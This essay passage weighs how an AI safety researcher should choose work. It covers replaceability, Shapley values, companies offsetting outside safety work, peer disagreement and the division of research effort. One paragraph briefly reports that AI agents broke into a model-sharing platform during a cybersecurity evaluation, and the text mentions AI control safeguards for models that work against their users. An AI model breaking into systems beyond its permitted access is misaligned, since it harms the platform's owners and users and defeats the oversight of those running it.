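Even among people who agree, comparative advantage is hard to judge, because it depends on how good everyone is at every role. It is easiest for two people who know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and his friend Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so it was obvious who should do which. Strangers have to rely on employers to compare them. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how much better you are than the next candidate, and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job.

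Christiano (2013) used the same kind of comparison to question the popular conclusion that replaceability favours earning money and paying others to do the work. MacAskill had argued that a charity worker is replaceable but a donor isn't, because whoever took the donor's well-paid job would give little away. Let V be what you would produce by working on a project and S the salary you could earn elsewhere, and let V′ and S′ be the same quantities for the person your money would hire. Your salary would hire S/S′ such people, who would produce V′ × S/S′. That is more than V only if V′/S′ is greater than V/S.

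For example, suppose you could either produce 10 units of direct work a year or earn $300,000 and use it to hire people who each produce 6 units for $100,000. Your salary would pay for three of them, who would produce 18 units, so you would accomplish more by earning. But anyone as able as you could probably earn $300,000 too, and you would have to match that to hire them. Christiano also thought that people paid to work on something they don't care about do it much worse. He tentatively concluded that effective altruists were undervaluing direct work.

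### Sharing credit

When several people were each necessary for a result, one approach is to divide the credit among them and have each person maximise their share. Sempere (2019) recommends something close to this in *Shapley values*. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needed both of them. Their impacts add up to 30, although the project did only 15 units of good.

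Two people can each be responsible for the same outcome without contradiction. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two people who find someone drowning. One performs CPR while the other calls an ambulance, and if both actions were necessary, each of them saved the life.

When donors fund organisations according to the impact each one claims, they can spend more than the work brings in. In a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours, the charity evaluator GiveWell does some research and another organisation, The Life You Can Save, publicises it. Together they bring in $10 of donations that neither could have raised alone. Each claims the full $10 as its own impact and raises $6 for its running costs, so donors spend $12 to produce $10. 80,000 Hours recommends that donors treat the two as a single organisation and compare the joint cost with the joint benefit. If GiveWell had already done the research,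 however, a donor could sensibly pay up to $10 for the publicity, because the research money would already have been spent.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total so that the shares always add up to it. To find it, imagine the participants joining one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders:

Shapley value = (sum of what the person adds on joining, over all orders) ÷ (number of orders)

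Alice and Bob can join project P in two orders. If Alice joins first, she adds nothing, because $1,000 doesn't pay for P, and Bob then adds 15. If Bob joins first, he adds nothing and Alice adds 15. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add in the two orders, (0 + 15) ÷ 2 = 7.5.

A person can also have a positive Shapley value with no counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither made a difference to whether it existed, but Sempere points out that each has a Shapley value of half the total. He applies the same method to a job worth 100 units with three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. No applicant has any counterfactual impact, but each has a Shapley value of 8.33, and the organisation that created the job has a Shapley value of 75.

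Sempere concludes that people should choose the action with the highest Shapley value. If Alice and Bob did that, they would fund Q and R, which have a Shapley value of 10 for each of them, instead of P, which has 7.5. He thinks they would fund P if they maximised counterfactual impact, but that depends on what each expects the other to do. If Alice expects Bob to fund R, her $1,000 would achieve nothing at P and 10 units at Q, so she would maximise her counterfactual impact by funding Q. They would both fund P only if each already expected the other to, and they could fix that by talking to each other.

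The advice does harm when the other person has already acted. Suppose Bob has paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. If Alice still compares 7.5 with 10, she funds Q, and the world gets 10 units when it could have had 15. Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that Bob's payment is now fixed and only Alice's choice remains open, so her Shapley value for completing P is 15. That is correct, but with one person left to choose, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact. The right comparison therefore depends on whose choices are still open, which can be hard to judge. Large funders deal with one another year after year, so a funder that treats another's grant as fixed this year may affect what the other offers next year.

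Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the related view that each person's contribution is an equal share of the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* discusses one of his cases, in which four people are needed to save a hundred lives, but one of them could instead save fifty people alone. If she counts her contribution to the joint rescue as only twenty-five lives, she will leave to save the fifty, and the hundred will die. Counting shares can also make a contribution look too large. If Leibniz had known that Newton was going to invent calculus anyway, half the credit would have been a poor reason to spend years on it.

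The size of a share also depends on how we group the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, a small charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all indispensable, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 for the same work. *Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) outlines an impossibility theorem for attributing value, similar to the one the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for voting, so any method of sharing credit will be unsatisfactory in some way.

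The Shapley value can still be useful for dividing a prize or judging a track record, but the researcher choosing between two jobs doesn't need it. She can compare everything that would happen if she took one job with everything that would happen if she took the other, without deciding who deserves credit.

### Companies that adjust their own safety work

Organisations respond to newcomers too. According to one 2026 argument, AI companies have commercial reasons to work on safety, since a model that causes harm damages the brand and can bring lawsuits or regulation. A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If outside researchers do the same safety work for free, the company can stop paying for it.

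Suppose 100 units of safety work is the most profitable amount for a company. If outsiders supply 10, the company does 90 itself, and the total is unchanged. This saves the company money, which it may spend on racing its competitors.

If this is right, it weakens the case for the researcher's interpretability offer, because interpretability is useful to companies. If companies cut half a position in interpretability for every outsider who joined the field, the marginal value of joining would fall from 0.0078 to 0.0039. Agent foundations has few commercial uses, so its marginal value would hardly change.

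Outside safety work fully displaces a company's own only if the company would otherwise have paid for that work. It would not have paid for work on catastrophes that no customer or court will penalise in time, and people who care about those catastrophes may do even the commercial work better than the company requires. Full displacement also requires that the company can buy as much safety work as it wants. If it is short of good researchers rather than money, an outsider's work adds to the total.

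Outside research can also make safety cheaper. Suppose somebody publishes a method that doubles the number of problems a company's safety team can find in a week. The company might meet its old standard with half the staff, or decide that a higher standard is now worth paying for. The argument gives no reason to expect the first response more than the second, and it includes no measurements of what companies have done.

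*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* describes a formal model in which competitors pay for both safety and performance, and each bears a cost if there is a disaster. When that cost rises for both of two competitors, both choose more safety. This supports the view that legal liability or regulation could increase safety work that companies would otherwise limit. The model doesn't include outside researchers, so it can't show whether their work displaces companies' own safety work.

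A company could also respond to better safety research by taking more risk. In a simple model, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is how capable the company makes its AI and S is the amount of safety work. The company values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is the value of a world without AI. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no AI if S is less than k. With k = 1 and two units of safety work, it chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. With four units, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. More safety work lowers the chance of survival here because each gain in capability is worth as much as the last and nothing else limits how far the company can go. If technical limits held C at 1, the same increase in safety work would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%.

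The second part of the 2026 argument is about warning signs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, which gave companies stronger reasons to invest in safety. Visible failures like this lead companies and governments to do more, which prevents further failures and then eases the pressure to act. Work that prevents small failures may therefore reduce later safety work by removing that pressure. On this view, outsiders should prefer work that doesn't prevent warning signs, such as ambitious alignment research or ways to verify a treaty, and political advocacy that can use a warning to get laws passed.

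But the pressure may come late or lead to bad rules, and the failures themselves hurt people. AI control refers to safeguards designed for models that may be working against their users. Followed strictly, the argument even suggests that companies should hold back these safeguards until models are capable enough to take over if the safeguards are missing. Nobody knows when that will be, and safeguards take time to put in place.

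## Whose beliefs to act on

So far the researcher has compared her offers using her own credences, 0.7 for interpretability (agenda A) and 0.3 for agent foundations (agenda B). Suppose she learns that her colleagues give B only 0.1. If A has 90 people and B has 10, then by her credences one more person is worth 3.9 times as much in B as in A. By her colleagues' credences, one more person is worth the same in either, because their credence in each agenda equals its share of the people. To use the marginal rule, she has to decide how much to adjust her credences in light of theirs.

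### Impressions and beliefs

Her 0.3 is an independent impression. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines this as what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people disagree. An impression can draw on other people's reasons, as far as you know them, but not on the fact that they hold their view. An all-things-considered belief also takes that fact into account. For example, Aird's impression is that a permanent dystopia may be more likely than human extinction. Few people who have thought hard about such risks seem to agree, so his all-things-considered belief is closer to what the rest believe. He uses that belief to choose his research.

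A person's impression can differ from the opinion she started with. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper about the same distinction, describes a logic team on which Ash sees the answer of her best teammate, Violet, before trying the problem herself. Ash then works through the problem and gets the opposite answer. That answer is her impression, even though she saw Violet's first and still thinks Violet is probably right. Similarly, the researcher can say without contradiction that she gets 0.3 when she thinks about B but believes something lower.

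### The case for deferring

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives exact definitions of complete deference. Let P be your probabilities and P′ an adviser's. You treat the adviser as an expert if, for any claim H,

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

If you learn that the weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, your own figure becomes 60%. This is a mistake when you know something the forecaster doesn't. Elga's example is a person who has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster says 5%, but would say something much higher if she knew. You treat an adviser as a guru if you adopt the probability the adviser would have after learning your extra information, X:

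P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Suppose the researcher has seen a promising unpublished result in agent foundations. Treating her colleagues as gurus means asking what they would think of B if they had seen the result too. If the answer is 0.15 instead of 0.1, B wins by 1.6 to 1, even though she has deferred entirely to their judgement.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, for example, you would conclude that she had lost her mind. Most advisers deserve partial deference. The simplest case is an epistemic peer, someone you think is as likely as you are to be right if the two of you disagree. Elga defends the equal weight view, under which, when you learn that a peer disagrees with you, you should think yourself no more likely than the peer to be right.

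He argues from what would follow if you favoured your own judgement. Suppose that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, that you start out thinking you are equally good at it, and that nobody tells you the results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident of your own verdict whenever you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could be almost certain that you were the better judge. But you would have learned only that the two of you often disagree, which is no evidence about who made the mistakes. The same problem arises if you give your own verdict any extra weight, however small.

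If she treats her colleagues' shared opinion as the view of one peer and gives it the same weight as her own, her credence in B is 0.2. The marginal value of B is 0.2/10 = 0.02 and that of A is 0.8/90 = 0.0089, so B's is still higher, by a factor of 2.25.

Averaging is a shortcut for Elga's actual rule, which is that you should be as confident that you're right as you would have been before thinking the question through, given what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. For example, you might have known that your friend couldn't think straight in hot weather, and been 80% confident that you would be right if the two of you disagreed on a hot day. If you then do disagree on a hot day, you can stay 80% confident.

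### Why the original evidence still counts

On the equal weight view, how well people reasoned doesn't matter once they know each other's opinions. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, finds this hard to believe. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2. One concludes 0.2, and the other misjudges the evidence and concludes 0.8. Equal weighting requires both to move to 0.5, so the person who was right has to change their credence as much as the person who was wrong.

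The result looks worse when both are wrong. If the evidence supports 0.3 but two careless peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, they will settle on 0.8 after comparing notes. On the equal weight view, this is now the reasonable thing for them to believe, although neither had a good reason for it before and neither has learned anything new about the subject.

Kelly still thinks that people who reason well should take other people's opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to many colleagues, who each independently judge it unsound. She should become less confident, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes and their verdicts are evidence that she has made one. Under Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, a person should weigh both the original evidence and the opinions people have formed about it. If enough people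 independently doubt a conclusion, their opinions can outweigh almost any evidence for it, though a strong proof can outweigh the doubts of a single colleague.

This seems right as an account of what makes a belief reasonable, but it doesn't give the researcher a number. Whether she should end up above or below 0.2 depends on whether the arguments about agent foundations support, say, 0.3 or 0.1. She can't tell which from her own confidence, since careless reasoning can feel as convincing as careful reasoning.

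She can compare reasons as well as credences. A commenter on Aird's post says that people may reject an idea because of a specific argument you haven't heard, or because they have never thought about it much and it isn't fashionable. If her colleagues have an argument against agent foundations that is new to her, it should change her impression. If most of them have never read a paper on the subject, their 0.1 is weak evidence and she can stay close to 0.3.

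### Who counts as a peer

If we had to give equal weight to every clever and well-informed person who disagrees with us, we would have to give up nearly all our controversial opinions. Elga answers that we seldom regard such people as peers. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether people have souls and whether rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these related questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be as reliable about it as she is.

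Ann can't also set aside the other questions. Once she has removed most of her moral and political outlook, she has no basis for judging whether Beth is good at ethics. Elga concludes that the equal weight view gives no definite instruction in disputes this deep. He accepts that when people agree about most things and differ on a few, the view does require them to revise their opinions, and by much more than most of us do.

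Disputes between research agendas are often more like Ann and Beth's than like a horse race. An agent foundations theorist and an interpretability researcher may also disagree about how much today's models reveal about far more capable ones, and about whether a mathematical theory of goals would apply to a neural network. Each can give the other's judgement less weight on the grounds that the other has been wrong about these related questions. A newcomer with no settled views on those questions has no such grounds for discounting her colleagues' judgement, and should defer more than a veteran would.

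Elga leaves open how to judge an adviser's reliability. One practical test is whether the adviser would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians learn fairly soon that a proof has failed, but people in AI safety may work for years on an agenda without learning whether it helps. That is a good reason to trust their rankings of agendas less than a mathematician's theorems. But the researcher has no more reason to trust her own ranking over theirs, because she gets the same poor feedback and has had less time to learn from it.

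### How many opinions a crowd contains

When 99 peers each say 0.1 and she says 0.3, the average is 0.102, and B's advantage almost disappears. Elga accepts that one person's view should get a hundredth of the weight in such a case. If 99 people as good as you at arithmetic all got one answer and you got another, you would assume they were right.

But they would have to have done the sum separately. Kelly gives the example of a student who believes something because her teacher does. The student may be reliable, perhaps more so than if she had tried to work it out alone, but her belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic truths (which depend on the world), while most of those trained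 at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that each group had reached its view by independent reasoning.

Statistics offers a way to discount such a crowd. Treat each person's credence as an imperfect measurement of the credence that the evidence supports. If n people are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as this many independent opinions:

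effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 99 colleagues and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 3.3. Adding more colleagues barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3.

How much weight this gives the researcher depends on where her own view came from. If she reached it independently of her colleagues, she counts as one opinion against 3.3, and her credence in B should be about 0.147. If she took the same courses and read the same posts as everybody else, her errors are correlated with theirs to the same degree, and her view should count for a hundredth after all. She may not notice this, because people are slower to see groupthink in themselves than in their field.

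| How she treats her colleagues' credence of 0.1 | Her credence in B | B's advantage over A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.3 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Gives it the same weight as her own | 0.2 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Counts 99 colleagues as 3.3 independent opinions | 0.147 | 1.55 to 1 |
| Counts them as 99 independent opinions | 0.102 | 1.02 to 1 |
| Adopts it completely | 0.1 | None |

A is never the better choice in this table, because her colleagues have already divided themselves in line with their credences and she is more optimistic about B than they are. Deferring to them only shrinks B's advantage. Deference could favour A if B had more people than her colleagues' credence in it justified. If they gave B only 0.05, A would be better by 2.1 to 1 if she adopted their figure, but B would still be better by 1.9 to 1 if she weighted their credence and her own equally.

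### When people report pooled beliefs

Opinions can also become correlated because people defer to one another. Suppose five people state their credence in B in turn. Ana has an impression of 0.5, and the other four have impressions of 0.1. Each wants to be modest, so each reports the average of their own impression and every report so far.

| | Impression | Average reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 |
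| Ben | 0.1 | (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.3 |
| Carla | 0.1 | (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.3 |
| Dev | 0.1 | (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.3 |
| Ella | 0.1 | (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.3 |

Carla hears Ana's impression twice, once from Ana and once inside Ben's report, and Dev and Ella hear it more often still. Ana's impression ends up as half of everyone else's stated belief, when it should be a fifth. A newcomer who averages the five reports gets 0.34, although the five impressions average 0.18. She also sees that four people all report 0.3 and may take that as strong confirmation, although none of them would have said 0.3 on their own. This is an information cascade, in which later opinions repeat earlier ones and look like fresh evidence.

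As a remedy, Aird recommends that people keep track of their impressions separately from their all-things-considered beliefs, feel free to report their impressions even when experts disagree, and make clear which of the two they are reporting. They should still base their decisions on their all-things-considered beliefs. In the example, the five people report impressions of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and anyone who hears all five can work out the average, 0.18.

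Aird's advice works less well when people have to infer beliefs from behaviour. A newcomer might count how many people have joined each agenda, but people who follow the advice choose their work using beliefs that already include other people's views. If fifty people joined interpretability because they trusted the same three researchers, they would seem to have reached fifty independent judgements in its favour, even if all of them report their own impressions honestly when asked. The newcomer should therefore give more weight to what people say about their impressions than to where they work.

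The remedy also depends on people keeping their impressions and beliefs separate. One commenter on Aird's post wonders whether people would come to treat opinions they first adopted out of deference as their own impressions. Another thinks it is hard to keep the two separate for long, and suggests that people whose main contribution is their opinions should pay less attention to what others believe. That would make their beliefs a worse guide for their own decisions but more useful to everyone who listens to them. Honest reporting also can't help when the impressions themselves come from a shared source. If Ana taught the other four, their impressions would resemble hers even before anyone deferred.

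Other commenters question the second half of the advice and think people should act on their own impressions. You know your own view in more detail than a borrowed one. If you act on somebody else's opinion, you may later find that you misunderstood it and that the work you chose doesn't help even if they are right. Another worry is that people who all act on the same pooled belief will crowd into the most popular option, when a community should spread itself across views. Aird replies that people's skills differ too much for everyone to follow their own ranking. If Alice favours X but is far better suited to Y, while Bob favours Y and could do X, both may want to swap. The crowding worry doesn't apply to people who use the pooled belief to work out marginal values, since they will avoid an agenda that is already full.

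In special cases, a person should act on an impression while disbelieving it. Ash's logic team has five players, and their majority answer counts. If Violet is right 90% of the time, the others are right 75% of the time, and all their errors are independent, *Six Roles for Inclination* puts the team's accuracy at about 93% when everyone votes for their own answer and at 90% when everyone copies Violet. By the same arithmetic, one player copying her leaves the team's accuracy unchanged, but a second lowers it to 90%, because Violet and two copiers are already a majority. But a researcher's work has its effect whatever the majority does, so when she chooses a job she needs the most accurate credence she can get.

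### Reasons to form a view of one's own

If pooled beliefs are usually the better guide, it is not obvious why a newcomer should spend months forming their own view. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic was told repeatedly, while entering the field, that newcomers needed an "inside view", an argument for their work that starts from plausible premises and doesn't rely on anyone's authority. The researcher found this advice so stressful that they nearly left AI safety. It also led them to list four reasons for following it and estimate how good each one is.

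The Anthropic researcher doubts the obvious reason to rely on one's own judgement, which is accuracy. A beginner can easily find several people who are cleverer and have thought about a question for longer, and the average of their views will probably be closer to the truth than her own. This doubt seems justified for large questions, such as which agenda is most promising. But a newcomer still needs some views of her own, because she has to decide whom to ask, and the people she asks will contradict one another.

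A second reason to think questions through yourself is that it helps the community. You may notice a gap in a popular argument, and people's own impressions can't prevent cascades unless they form some. The Anthropic researcher accepts this but wouldn't spend more than 5% of their effort on it. That could be too low, since most of the benefit goes to other people, but few newcomers will find a flaw that the whole field has missed.

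The Anthropic researcher ranks motivation first, because it is very hard to work on something you don't believe in. This difficulty varies from person to person. Someone who is happy to carry out a plan a trusted colleague has endorsed loses little motivation by deferring.

The remaining reason is the quality of the research. A researcher makes many small decisions a day about what to try next and which odd result to follow up, and needs a picture of the problem to make them well. Suppose ten good researchers all believe different things, and you give each a 10% chance of being right. The Anthropic researcher argues that you would do better to pick one at random, fully adopt their views and work on their agenda than to divide your attention among all ten.

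This is true only if a person's work has increasing returns. Splitting your time equally among ten agendas guarantees that a tenth of it goes to the right one, while spending it all on one agenda gives a 10% chance that all of it does. If output rose in proportion to time, the two plans would be equally good in expectation. Concentrating is better because a year on one problem usually achieves more than ten times as much as five weeks on it. The example supports working within somebody's view, but since you pick that person at random, it gives no reason to prefer an agenda because you believe in it yourself. A newcomer can get the same benefit by borrowing a mentor's picture of the problem, which is roughly what the Anthropic researcher did, while still deferring a good deal on big decisions.

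A stricter argument from 2026 is that people who can't say why alignment is hard can't tell whether their own project matters, and may do competent research that reduces no risk. Its author had talked with about 75 people on AI safety and governance fellowships, and thought a large share of them couldn't explain from first principles why advanced AI is dangerous. Such a gap wouldn't matter in a mature field like chemistry, where a chemist can find out what is known and work on what isn't without asking why chemistry is important, but AI safety isn't yet that kind of field.

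The conversations were informal and mostly with people in governance, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is among technical researchers. The argument also doesn't account for good mentors. A newcomer can ask a mentor she trusts whether a project matters and get a better answer than her own. This becomes harder when the project changes. If an experiment fails and there are three possible follow-ups, she needs to know which is still relevant to the danger, and her mentor may not be there to ask. So the argument applies most strongly to people who set the direction of research, and less to an engineer on somebody else's project. The 2026 argument also includes the concession that many people acquire their understanding by doing research, so a newcomer can reasonably start before she has it.

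The suggested exercises take little enough effort to try either way. One is to write out the case for AI being dangerous without looking anything up, and notice where the argument stops. Another is to read one senior researcher closely enough to predict their answers to new questions.

### Conviction and output

Motivation is a good reason for following one's own view only if it leads to more or better work. The researcher thinks agent foundations (B) will probably turn out not to matter. If she joins it for its marginal value, she may work less well than she would on interpretability (A), which she believes in. To justify choosing A, she would have to be 3.9 times as productive there as in B by her own credences, or 2.25 times with a pooled credence of 0.2 in B.

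*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 studies of more than 200,000 people at school, at work and in sport. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, had correlations of 0.21 to 0.45 with performance. It predicted the quality of performance better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity, so intrinsic motivation is more relevant to research than to work such as packing boxes.

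To turn a correlation into a multiple, we need to know how much people's output varies. 80,000 Hours put the impact of top performers at 10 to 100 times that of the median person. Suppose this describes the best 1% of researchers, and that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Now compare someone one standard deviation below average in motivation, who is less motivated than about 84% of people, with someone one standard deviation above, who is more motivated than about 84%. The table shows how many times as much we would expect the more motivated person to produce.

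| | Correlation of 0.21 | Correlation of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best 1% produce 10 times the median** | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| **Best 1% produce 100 times the median** | 2.3 times | 5.9 times |

If the researcher relies on her own credences, conviction would probably not justify choosing A, because only the bottom right-hand figure exceeds 3.9. If she gives her colleagues equal weight, she needs a multiple of 2.25, and three of the four figures reach it, two of them barely. In this example, deferring to her colleagues about which agenda is promising strengthens her case for doing the work she finds motivating.

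These multiples are probably too high. The studies compare different people, while she needs to know how her own output would differ between two jobs. Doing something well also makes people enjoy it, so part of the correlation comes from performance raising motivation. And intrinsic motivation isn't the same as believing in a cause. She might love the mathematics of agent foundations while thinking it a long shot, so the difference in her motivation could be small or even favour B. She would learn more from spending a few months on a small project in each field than from the averages.

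Enthusiasm can also distort credences. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 0.1 in B, but someone adopts 0.2 because he loves theory. B then looks 2.25 times as good as A instead of equally good, the same effect as if he had become 2.25 times as productive at B. If he also multiplies by 1.5 because enjoying the work really does make him more productive, B looks 3.4 times as good. Because he has counted his enthusiasm twice, he overrates B, which is only 1.5 times as good as A.

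Fear can also distort credences. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, the writer describes liking effective altruism but finding its concern with AI strange. Afraid of concluding that the risk didn't matter, the writer didn't really want to reach a conclusion. Someone whose salary and friends are tied to a research agenda has more to lose by deciding that it is useless.

Elga applies his account of deference to a person's past and future selves, which gives the researcher some protection. You shouldn't defer to a future self whose judgement you expect to be impaired, just as knowing that you will feel confident about driving after several drinks is no reason to plan to drive home. If the researcher expects a year in interpretability to raise her credence in it to 0.9 whatever the results, that is no reason to move towards 0.9 now. If she takes the job and is at 0.9 a year later,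 she should ask what she has learned that would have persuaded her before she joined. If she can't think of anything, she should give her earlier 0.7 at least as much weight as her new opinion.

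## How a research community should divide its effort

Since the 1970s, philosophers of science have asked whether a community of reasonable people could do badly because its members agree and all work on the same idea. They call the subject the division of cognitive labour.

### Two ways to find a molecule

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

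Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that it produces the answer when n people use it. One version is

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly its chance of success approaches p as workers are added. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

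Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.1 for both. If everyone uses X-rays, the chance of finding the structure is 60%. With N people in total, Kitcher's formula for the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

This puts 53 people on X-rays and 47 on models, and the chance of success rises to 89%. When everyone uses X-rays, the hundredth person raises the chance of success by only about three in a million, while the first model-builder would raise it by almost three percentage points. The best split is much more even than the odds because, on this curve, 53 people are enough to get nearly all the benefit of X-rays. A community of seven or fewer should put everyone on X-rays. Under logarithmic returns, the best split of 100 people would be 67 to 33.

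The own-credence rule does badly here even though everyone's credences are correct. Chemists who arrived one at a time and followed the marginal rule would reach the best split without a planner. But they would have to judge how much they would add, which is easy to confuse with how likely their team is to succeed. Kitcher also considers chemists who know where everyone else is working and choose whichever method would be more likely to succeed once they joined. They all end up on X-rays too, because each arrival makes the larger team a little more likely to succeed.

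Kitcher's historical examples are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had abandoned it, and he was wrong. Kitcher thinks both communities were better off for having such people. Histories of science cover stubborn minorities who were right more than those who wasted their careers, so a few cases can't show how large a minority should be.

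### Believing an idea and working on it

Kitcher accepts that the chemists could all be right to believe X-rays are the better bet without all working on them, but he thinks this distinction solves nothing for a person considered alone. If you want true beliefs and nobody else is working on the question, you should usually pursue the theory that is likelier to be true. Working on the other theory makes sense once colleagues are pursuing the likelier one.

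Later philosophers have given more reasons to pursue an idea without believing it. In *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025), accepting a theory means treating it as true, and pursuing it means developing it, applying it and working out how to test it. Whether to pursue it depends on what people can expect to learn and what the work will require. Physicists study the Ising model, a simplified picture of magnetism, although they know it is false. Before they found the Higgs boson in 2012, they could expect to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not the particle existed.

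The same distinction matters for the researcher choosing between interpretability (agenda A) and agent foundations (agenda B). Suppose two years of work on B would show whether it can succeed, while two years on A would leave everyone as unsure as before. She could then rank work on B higher by her own credences, even if she doesn't think B is more likely to succeed, and without considering how many people work on each agenda.

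This makes the own-credence rule more sensible, but if everyone agrees about the costs and the likely lessons, they will still all pick the same project unless they also consider who is already working on it. Wells (2026) includes that consideration in *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics*, where a theory's credence is only one input to the decision to pursue it. Physicists may choose a less likely theory because a large, established group is already working on the favourite and they have a better chance of recognition elsewhere.

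### How the pursuit of credit spreads people out

Kitcher also imagines selfish chemists, who each want a prize for finding the structure. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, so a chemist's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With the figures above, nobody gains by switching once 68 people use X-rays and 32 build models. The group's chance of finding the structure is then 88.7%, compared with 89.4% for the best split and 60% for the high-minded chemists.

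The resemblance to the marginal rule is exact in a simple case. Suppose the people on whichever agenda turns out to matter will split a fixed prize equally. The researcher's expected share from an agenda is then her credence in it divided by its headcount, which is also its marginal value under logarithmic returns. If she cared only about the prize, she would therefore make the same choice as under the marginal rule. But this works only if the judges eventually learn which agenda mattered. AI safety researchers get most of their recognition long before anyone knows that, from colleagues who have their own credences about which agenda will matter.

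Scientists compete under a harsher rule than Kitcher's chemists, because only the first to make a discovery gets the credit. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this priority rule helps society allocate effort among research programmes. A scientist who joins the more promising programme has a good chance of being on a successful team. But if both programmes succeed, only one gets the credit, so the less promising one can still attract people.

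Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, doubted that credit reliably goes to whoever is first. News of a discovery spreads through personal contacts, so a well-connected scientist may get the credit for something another scientist found at the same time. In one of their simulations, scientists from a long-established group won 42% of such contests against members of a newer group, lost 17% and tied the rest. When scientists chose programmes partly by whether people like them got credit there, a community that had started with the best division of effort soon moved away from it.

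They measured the damage by how many people were in the wrong programme, which makes it look worse than it is. With 100 scientists, their formulas give a best split of 70 to 30, with a 92.2% chance of at least one success. If 20 people move the wrong way, the chance is still 91.7%, and with everyone in the better programme it is 90.9%. The unfairness to the scientists who lose credit may be a bigger problem than the lost discoveries.

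Credit also works poorly when a method makes little progress until many people work on it. Kitcher's other return function rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose each method reaches its full potential with 30 people, and all 100 chemists are using X-rays. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Someone who left to build models alone would have a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody leaves. If eight people left together, each would have a slightly better chance than before, and others would then follow. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors could be useful here because their students move with them. People following the marginal rule would switch without such help in this example, because even a lone model-builder adds a little, while the hundredth X-ray chemist adds nothing.

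Competition can also draw too many people to one problem. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists deciding whether to leave their usual work and race for a major discovery. Each scientist's chance of winning is proportional to their scientific capital, meaning their skill and resources. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. Entering the race uses up 4 units of value, the prize is worth 20, and scientists give up the rewards of their usual work while they race.

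Alone, Alice would expect to gain 11 after these costs. If Bob joins, he expects to gain 1, and her expected gain falls to 6. Carol stays out because she would expect to lose. Bob's arrival lowers the scientists' total expected gain by 4, although he is better off. It also cuts the average time to the answer from 0.5 to 0.33 units, and society benefits only if that speedup is worth more than 4. Bob wins credit for discoveries that Alice would have made a little later, and treating all of that credit as his impact is the error people make when they ignore replaceability.

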